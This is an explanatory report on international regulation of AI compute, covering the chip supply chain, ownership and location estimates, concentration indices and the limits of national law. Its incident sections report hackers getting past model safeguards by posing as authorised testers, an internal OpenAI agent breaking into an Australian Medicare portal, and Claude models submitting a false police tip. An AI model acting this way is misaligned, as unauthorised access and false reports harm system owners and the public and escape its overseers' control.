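# International Regulation of AI Infrastructure and Compute Concentration

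## What is AI infrastructure, and what could international rules add?

AI infrastructure consists of specialised chips and the factories that make them, data centres, power, networks, and the cloud services that rent out processing power. A few companies, most of them American, own most of that processing power, while people in every country use the AI systems that run on it, and some are harmed by them. States regulate AI mainly through national law. Since 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on the most advanced AI models, officials and researchers have also debated international rules. Some proposed rules would limit dangerous uses of AI. Others would reduce the control that a few companies and countries have over the infrastructure, or give other countries a share of it.

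### From the lithography machine to the user

An AI chip is a piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, the tiny switches a computer uses to calculate. The more transistors a manufacturer fits onto a chip, the more the chip can compute, so much of the industry's effort goes into making circuits finer. Lithography machines draw the circuits by projecting patterns of light onto the silicon. The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and the machines that use it come from the Dutch company ASML. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD, points out that ASML itself depends on a large network of suppliers and owns part of the business that makes its optics.

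The machines go to fabrication plants, or fabs, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. A leading fab takes years to build and earns back its cost only at very large scale, so most companies that design AI chips own no fab. Nvidia and AMD, both American, use specialised software to design chips and pay a manufacturer to produce them. Their main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally developed for video games. It suits AI because it performs many calculations at the same time. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the software most developers use to program its chips. Google and Amazon design chips too, mainly for their own data centres.

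A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make this memory. Packaging plants join processor and memory into one working part, and other firms build these parts into servers. This last stage is hard to trace. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), it is spread across Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico.

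A data centre houses thousands of servers that work together over very fast connections, and supplies the electricity and cooling they need. Some owners use the whole facility themselves. Others sell access to it as a cloud service, which lets customers use processing power over a network only when they need it. This is called a "public cloud" because anyone may buy access, not because it is publicly owned. The largest cloud and data-centre companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Meta builds its data centres mainly for its own use, and some writers, including Jackson and Hogg, use the term only for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three biggest sellers of cloud services. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave rent out AI chips and little else.

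Model developers are the cloud's most demanding customers. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models largely in data centres run by other companies, and they can have close ties to those companies. In November 2024, Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud division its primary training partner. Google develops models in its own data centres on chips it designs. Users are at the end of the chain. A clinic in Nairobi that asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's file sends the request to a data centre, quite possibly on another continent, and gets an answer within seconds. The clinic could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the model itself, and run it on its own computer if it can get one that is powerful enough.

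"Chain" is a simplification. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a network of specialised industries, and several companies operate in more than one of them. The most important point for regulation is that the parts of this network are in different countries. A Dutch export rule, an earthquake in Taiwan or an American sanction can change what the clinic in Nairobi can do.

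### Training, running and measuring a model

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a developer feeds huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters until its output improves. This can take months and occupy a large part of a company's chips. Running the trained model on new input, such as a user's question, is called inference. One answer needs very little processing power compared with training, but a popular service produces enormous numbers of them, at all hours and without noticeable delay.

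Both activities consume compute, the processing power that chips supply. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, 10,000 times as much. These figures are totals for a whole training run, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Nvidia's H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add them up. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for one another.

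A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. In 2023, US President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which set the threshold for developers to report to the government at 10²⁶ FLOP. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also ties some duties to training compute.

Belfield argues for counting the operations used in training because a developer can say beforehand how much compute it plans to use, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities for certain until after training, and sometimes not until people are using it. A threshold also exempts everyone below it. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and they carry out perhaps one or two a year. Belfield concedes that the threshold would catch the wrong models if better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from much less compute.

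### Harm from use and concentration of control

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported on four hacking groups that had used AI models to run attacks with little human direction. One group, working in Spanish and English, targeted health care providers in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which draws on an account in the magazine WIRED. The four groups mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They got past the models' safeguards, often by presenting the attack as authorised security testing. The attacks did not take great skill. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that two of the groups broke into "numerous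 organizations" even though they used only simple software to connect the model to its tools.

This is use-related harm, which comes from what somebody did with a system or from what the system did in operation. Many examples are crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases of cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and attempted biological misuse. The harm can also be unintentional. For example, a model that a public agency has trained on its old records may repeat the discrimination in them and deny people services they are entitled to.

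The second kind of problem can arise without any misuse. Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, recalls that in October 2019 the American software company Adobe announced that it would shut off its cloud services throughout Venezuela to comply with a US executive order. Within weeks, Adobe obtained a licence from the US government and restored them. Adobe sells design and document software, not AI compute, but a hyperscaler under a similar order could cut off a country's access to AI models. In Russia, the IT firm Softline warned its customers that they would lose Microsoft and Amazon cloud products, a withdrawal that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links to the EU's twelfth package of sanctions.

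Structural concentration, the control of AI infrastructure by few companies or countries, exposes a country to such a decision regardless of what anyone uses a particular system for. A customer with ten comparable suppliers under ten governments could lose one with little harm. A cut-off is only one possible result of concentration; others include high prices and long waits for chips. Some cut-offs also have good reasons, and many people would defend the sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Christakis stresses that governments have seldom forced companies to suspend core digital services, and when they have, the targets have usually been narrow.

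If every country had required model developers to check a customer's identity and authority before letting a model probe computer networks, the groups in CrowdStrike's report would have had a harder time, but Venezuela's position would have been the same. A rule requiring cloud companies to keep hospitals and other essential services connected for a year after any sanction would give Venezuelan hospitals some security, but it would leave Argentine hospitals as open to attack as before.

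### National, regional and international rules

National rules come from a single state and apply on its territory and to any companies or goods it can otherwise reach. That reach may be extensive if the state has a large market or makes scarce chips. Regional rules come from a group of neighbouring states with common institutions. The main example in AI is the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and applies directly in all member states. International rules are agreed between states across regions, by treaty or less formally, and usually bind only the states that accept them.

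At each of these levels, a commitment may be binding, meaning that breaking it has legal consequences, or non-binding, meaning that it relies on reputation and goodwill. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, is non-binding, and so are the safety promises that AI companies made at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Binding commitments are not always stricter than non-binding ones. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares the policies of seven countries and the EU, notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, yet it relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity instead of fines. A government can also press companies to meet a voluntary standard without passing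 a law, by buying only from those that meet it.

### Five things an international rule can add

The simplest addition is a common minimum standard. Member countries could agree, for instance, to require developers to notify the authorities before any training run above a given threshold, while each stays free to require more. A shared minimum is meant to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to the country with the laxest rules. However, it doesn't stop companies from moving to countries that haven't joined the agreement.

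Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the others' safety certificates. Without it, if South Korea, Canada and Brazil all require safety tests, a developer may have to go through much the same test three times. The three laws need not be identical, but each government has to trust the others' testers, so in practice these agreements tend to rest on some common minimum standards.

An international rule can also make sharing information a duty, and settle who must report what, to whom and how fast. CrowdStrike was able to study the four hacking groups by luck, because all of them had left their systems open on the web. Anthropic shares intelligence about misuse with authorities at its own discretion. The revoked US order provided for American cloud companies to report large computing jobs for foreign customers to the US government, but the customer's own government would have heard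 of them only if the US government chose to tell it.

Joint enforcement means that states act together against rule-breakers. In an ordinary case, an American court might order a developer to give its logs to an Argentine prosecutor. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" goes much further. Countries that make advanced chips would refuse to sell them to a state unless an international agency had certified that state's regulation of the most capable models.

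The last function, redistribution of access, bears most directly on structural concentration. The agreement provides chips, money to buy them, reserved hours in a foreign data centre, or use of a finished model to those who lack them. Belfield's proposed agency would promote research and access as half of its mandate, alongside its work on safety. Redistribution can ease a country's shortage of compute without changing who owns the data centres, so a country that receives hours on someone else's machines still depends on the owner.

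Real proposals usually combine several of these. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13 percent. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Indian law did not require it to and no public evidence shows that the EU told it to. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services shortly before the hearing. To prevent such conflicts, Christakis proposes common definitions of how sanctions apply to digital services, quick contact between the authorities concerned, and protection for essential services. The definitions and the protection would be a common minimum, and the contact would be a form of shared information.

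### Complementing national law or replacing it

When an international rule complements national law, the agreement sets what each state must achieve, and each state passes its own statute, supervises companies through its own regulator, and hears disputes in its own courts. Under Belfield's scheme, for example, the international agency would certify and monitor national regulatory systems, while national authorities would continue to deal with the developers. If the agreement sets only a minimum, a country with stricter rules can keep them.

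An international rule that replaces national law applies directly to companies and overrides laws passed by a country's parliament. States then give up the power to decide differently, and they cannot be stricter where the common rule also sets a maximum. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this than most arrangements between states because it applies without national laws to put it into effect, though member states' authorities share enforcement with EU institutions.

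The choice matters most for countries with small administrations. Prabhakar and colleagues note that an agency needs people who can test an AI system before use and monitor it afterwards, and funding that lasts beyond the first announcement. A state without these can sign a complementary agreement and pass the statute it requires, but still have no staff to follow up when a developer fails to report.

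## How concentrated is AI compute, and who controls it?

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents AI chips from Oracle, whose data centres for Chinese customers are reportedly outside China. Analysts would assign these chips to the United States if they count by owner, to the country hosting the data centres if they count by location, and to China if they count by user. American export controls, the host country's law and Chinese law may all apply. Published figures on the concentration of compute often differ because some count chips by owner and others by location or user.

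### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of who owns AI chips. Companies seldom disclose how many they buy, so Epoch first estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have supplied, using the suppliers' revenue, typical chip prices and analysts' reports. It then assigns the chips to owners, attributing Google's and Amazon's own designs to those two companies and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group.

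Nvidia's sales are harder to trace, because it has many customers and often sells through firms that assemble servers. It tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI splits that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, which imply that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of the revenue in 2024 and Meta for 11 percent. It then compares the result with each company's capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share to about 13 percent, because the older figure would have meant that the portion of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia shrank during a building boom. It also allows for hyperscalers paying perhaps 5 to 10 percent less than other customers, which gets them 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average price suggests.

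Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses each chip's top rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, twice its rate in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise.

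Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Google buys fewer Nvidia chips than Microsoft or Meta but leads because of the chips it designs itself, called TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of its H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the total, and their share has fallen over time. That figure excludes chips smuggled into China despite US export controls and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

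These shares stop at the end of 2025 and may already be out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026, Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about half of Google's TPU stock nine months earlier. Not all of these are for Google, since Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth by early 2026, and Epoch AI thought Anthropic might end up owning 10 to 20 percent of that year's production. Around the turn of the year, Nvidia's sales were also growing faster to other customers than to the hyperscalers. The 71 percent share could have risen or fallen since the end of 2025.

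### Where the chips are

The best-known figures on where AI compute is located come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists individual computing clusters. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China 15 percent. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, repeats these shares and adds less than 5 percent for the European Union and 5 percent for all other countries. These shares come from a sample that covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses similar data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

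A newer method uses customs records to track chips across borders, then adds the chips that countries make for themselves. Using this method, Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Lists of sites have also grown but remain incomplete. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, describes an Epoch AI list from July 2026 with more than 60 very large data centres, equal to roughly 27 percent of deployed AI compute. Three of the top 60 are in China. The 27 percent figure is imprecise because the list includes sites still under construction.

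China's share is therefore 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on the source. The figures differ partly because the 15 percent is for early 2025 and China's share has been falling, and partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Nvidia sold these chips, so the world total already includes them, but under other owners. Counting the median estimate as China's would raise its ownership share from just over 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, and counting the highest estimate would raise it to about 13 percent.

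China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate the share at around 11 percent, measured in electrical power. The share is lower when measured in computing capacity, because Chinese companies own many chips that do fewer calculations per watt.

Figures of 90 percent or more usually combine the American and Chinese shares or count only the compute used to train well-known models. Adding shares of 75 and 15 percent gives 90 percent, but the customs-based shares add up to only 82. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute used to train them. A data centre in Ireland that only answers users' questions adds nothing to that total.

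Marty and Warin (2025), in *TERRITORIAL CONTROL OF DATA AND COMPUTE IN GENERATIVE AI*, defend the emphasis on training. They argue that the ability to set a frontier model's parameters is the scarce asset, and that countries without it depend on those that have it. That is a good reason to track training separately, but training alone is a poor measure of compute as a whole because running models also takes a great deal of compute. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other.

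### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's ownership data count rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much compute each company uses. OpenAI's use is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Under assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, 1.9 gigawatts converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The median estimates for the others are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Google does not say exactly how much of its compute DeepMind gets, so DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

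Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published four months before those estimates, concluded that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share depends on how many chips were running, because some of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were still in server factories or waiting for electricity. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 16 million were in operation, and if they take six months, about 12 million were. The five medians from the later estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the larger figure and 51 percent of the smaller. The paper's conclusion is therefore likely to be right, but with little margin if installation is slow.

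The rest of the compute is used for less publicized work. Meta uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements appear on Instagram, and Google uses its chips for similar tasks across its products. Smaller developers train their own models, and many companies run open-weight ones. A rule that covered only the best-known developers would not apply to much of this compute.

Anthropic and OpenAI's share of AI compute will probably grow. Epoch AI calculates that if they together use 20 percent and expand their compute a third faster than the rest of the world, they will double that share in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. These growth rates are an illustration, not a forecast, and would require enormous spending. Anthropic has at least kept up its pace, spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh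 You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of its money goes to a competitor, xAI. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models.

### Whose law reaches them

Legal reach can't be expressed as a single percentage, because several laws usually apply to the same chip. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it produces or operates. They link Swiss-based companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one position located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips for others. A government can inspect a facility on its territory or cut off its power, and it can give orders to a company headquartered in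 the country. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection proves control.

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and xAI about 550,000. Adding the five hyperscalers' compute brings American companies' share of the world's AI compute to at least 78 percent. The US government can give these companies orders that take effect abroad. Adobe, for example, announced its withdrawal from Venezuela because of a US order.

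Some governments want data centres beyond the reach of American authorities. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that a government outside the United States supports in the national interest. These projects brought in about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies rather than states own most of them. A French firm that runs a data centre in France can ignore an order sent to an American head office, but if it uses Nvidia chips, American export rules can still affect its next delivery of chips.

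### Concentration along the supply chain

Compute owners depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. Jackson and Hogg list six segments where reported shares are very high.

| Segment | One company has over 80% | Three companies have over 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography tools | ASML | |
| Advanced AI chip fabrication | TSMC | |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | |
| High-bandwidth memory | | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
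| Cloud services | | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Chip-design software | | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens |

The OECD has not defined these segments as economic markets. A competition authority defines a market by asking which products customers could switch to if the price rose, and the answer can change a company's share considerably. The GPU row, for example, leaves out Google's TPUs, which do much the same work and make up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute. If TPUs count as competitors, Nvidia's share of the installed total must be lower than its share of GPUs. The cloud row draws on studies of cloud services in general, most of which are used for purposes other than AI.

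Jackson and Hogg do not regard concentration as a problem in itself. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia together spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024, and high profits may be what makes such spending worthwhile. Once a company dominates its market, though, it may put more effort into keeping rivals out than into improving its products. Whether any of these companies has broken competition law is a separate question.

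### A concentration index for compute owners

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market of a hundred equal-sized companies scores 100. Squaring makes large shares count for more, so a market with one very large company scores higher than one with several medium-sized companies. The table applies the index to rounded estimates from Epoch AI's ownership data, with 20 million H100-equivalents as the total.

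| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 8 |
| Sum | 15.6 million | 78% | 1,253 |

The index leaves out about 22 percent of the total. Chinese companies hold 5 percent, and the remaining 17 percent is Epoch AI's "other" category, which covers smaller cloud firms, sovereign AI projects, research laboratories, and companies that buy chips for themselves. If thousands of tiny owners shared the missing 22 percent, the index would stay near 1,250. If "other" were one company and all the Chinese owners another, they would add 289 and 25 points, raising the index to 1,567.

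That higher figure is unrealistic. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no company in the "other" category should hold more than about 4.3 percent. Although that category is a large gap in the data, it would add only about 90 points even if it consisted of companies nearly that big. The index therefore lies between roughly 1,250 and 1,350.

The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Ownership of compute falls well below that, even though five owners hold 71 percent, because the index is much lower when several companies split a share than when one company holds it all. Nvidia's share of over 80 percent gives the GPU segment an index above 6,400. The index is also high for countries. Using the customs-based shares, the United States and China alone contribute 72² + 10², or 5,284. By this measure,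 compute is far more concentrated among countries than among cloud companies, which matters to anyone worried about dependence on a single government.

The index also counts all compute as if it were on the market. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps a large part of its chips for its own products. A start-up that wants to rent 10,000 chips therefore has a smaller pool to choose from. Companies' shares of that pool differ from their shares of all compute, and the ownership data do not show them.

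### What the data cannot show

Control of AI compute often depends on a contract. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it without owning a stake. Epoch AI attributes compute to the cloud company in such cases and says it applies no strict legal test of ownership. Its figures do not include lease length, the customer's renewal rights, or who gets priority when chips are short. A tenant with exclusive use for ten years may have more control over the machines than their owner does, while a tenant whose contract the owner can end at a month's notice has very little.

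It can be unclear which company's compute a chip should count toward. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the machines. Epoch AI estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent, and possibly by as much as 50 percent.

H100-equivalents are an imperfect guide to what an owner can do, because they measure rated speed but not memory or the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for serving users. By one newer measure in Epoch AI's overview, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated compute grew 2.6-fold. Owners with the newest equipment may therefore be further ahead than their shares of H100-equivalents suggest.

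Hidden capacity is the largest unknown, above all in China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips over the same two years. *No Red Flags*, by the semiconductor analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the Abilene data centre's ratio of about 860 per megawatt. The total would be lower if the chips were older, and the estimate may include deliveries from 2026.

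Even chips in a known place can be hard to classify. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Beijing had not approved imports on that scale. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100s, more than half of the compute that Epoch AI credited to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The chips would appear in a count of sales but not in a count of working data centres.

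## Why might national rules on the use of AI fall short?

A national rule on the use of AI is easiest to enforce when the developer, the data centre, the user and the victim are all in the country that made it. This is rarely the case outside the United States. Supporters of international rules argue that harm reaches countries that had no say over the AI system that caused it, and that regulators there may have no power over the foreign developer or data centre. They also argue that a country with strict rules will lose business to countries with lax ones. The usual reply is that a country or bloc with a large market can make foreign companies obey its rules without a treaty, as the EU is trying to do with its AI Act.

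### An American agent in an Australian portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent at OpenAI that was researching medical spending broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by searching the web and running code. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health body.

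The website publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The agent discovered that the site's server would carry out instructions sent through the public page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive". He also said that no AI agent was previously known to have gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

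No Australian agency had bought or approved the agent, so a law on how Australian organisations use AI would have made no difference. OpenAI decided which safeguards to leave out and what the agent could reach. More such cases are likely, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which mentions later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of comparable incidents outside Australia. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use.

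Australia could have prevented this breach by fixing the portal. Marles compared the portal's security to a fence that was not very high, and Australian security agencies didn't notice the break-in until OpenAI told them. PM&C recommends replacing old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet, which Australia can do without foreign cooperation. But every agency in every country would have to do the same, whereas a safeguard on the agent would have protected them all at once.

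Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to inform his government. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of agent runs, had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

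A law requiring companies to report a breach within three days of discovering it would have shortened the delay by almost four weeks. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI does not appear to have known about the breach for most of that time. To shorten that period, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents as they run, and Australian inspectors would have to check what goes on inside a company in California.

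The border explains only part of the delay. In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Although Anthropic is an American company, the police did not hear of it for about two months, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). A reporting duty in American law might have helped the Philadelphia police and, if it covered foreign victims, Services Australia too.

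### Jurisdiction and power

Australia probably had jurisdiction over OpenAI, meaning the legal authority to apply its laws to the company. The computer offences in Australia's federal Criminal Code can cover acts committed entirely abroad if they have a result in Australia. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that the states and territories have similar offences. Prime Minister Albanese said in September that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*, 2026), and several specialists wanted a prosecution (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). But when reporters asked Albanese on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

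The harder problem is proving intent. To convict someone of unauthorised access to restricted data under the Criminal Code, prosecutors must prove that the person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Marles described the breach as unintended. A company can be guilty if it permitted the offence, even tacitly, but the staff and most of the records that could prove this are presumably in the United States. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, can protect computers abroad, but it also generally requires intent. Prosecutors would have had much the same difficulty proving intent if OpenAI had been a Sydney company.

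Australia can fix that part of its law on its own. The review proposes a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. A company would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, so prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended a break-in.

Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's guide, suggests that a person whose data an autonomous system has exposed could also bring a civil claim for serious invasion of privacy and subpoena evidence. Such a claim would probably fail in the Medicare case, because the agent apparently saw nobody's personal records.

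In practice, Australia relied heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. OpenAI told the agency which weakness the AI agent had used, but officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the company briefed them on 22 September. OpenAI later apologised and promised an Australian task force to guard against further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). PM&C calls the company's later engagement constructive but judges the timing and method of its first notice inadequate.

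The Australian government now wants powers that don't depend on companies' goodwill. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. Legislation is due in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing.

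Such a regulator could fine a foreign company, but it could not send inspectors into an American data centre without the company's consent or American help. It would have more influence over a company with assets, contracts or customers in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals as one possible lever. PM&C also recommends persuading leading developers to set up research and training in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. The government therefore often has reason to be strict with the same companies it wants to attract.

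The United States has far more direct power over OpenAI and Anthropic than Australia does. A good American safety law would also protect Australians, probably more than a treaty that the United States had not joined. But American lawmakers answer to American voters and have little reason to adopt safeguards that mostly benefit foreigners. A treaty would at least let Australia demand protection that it otherwise gets only when American interests coincide with its own.

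### Would stricter rules drive companies away?

If one country requires a licence for large data centres and its neighbour does not, a company may build next door. The first country would then lose the investment and still be exposed to whatever the company does there. Governments that expect this may write weaker rules than they would like, even if no company ever moves. The argument depends on how much a rule costs compared with the other things companies consider when choosing a site.

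*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) provides figures that help test it. Its financial model, built for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The model covers chips, construction, electricity, staff, taxes, revenue and the time needed to start operating. It values an American data centre of this size at about $10 billion, counting twelve years of operation and whatever value remains at the end. The last column below shows each loss as a share of that $10 billion.

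| Change to a US data centre | Loss of value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | 5.4% |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million | 4.4% |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million | 3.4% |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | 1.8% |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million | 1.7% |
| Electricity costs 25% more | $110 million | 1.1% |

A licensing review that added three months would therefore cost about 1.8 percent of the data centre's value, roughly as much as a 40 percent rise in electricity prices and a little over half as much as losing state tax incentives. The data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a three-month wait postpones almost $600 million of revenue. The operator loses less than that because it earns much of the money later, but the delay makes that money worth less and leaves some of the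 operator's capital idle.

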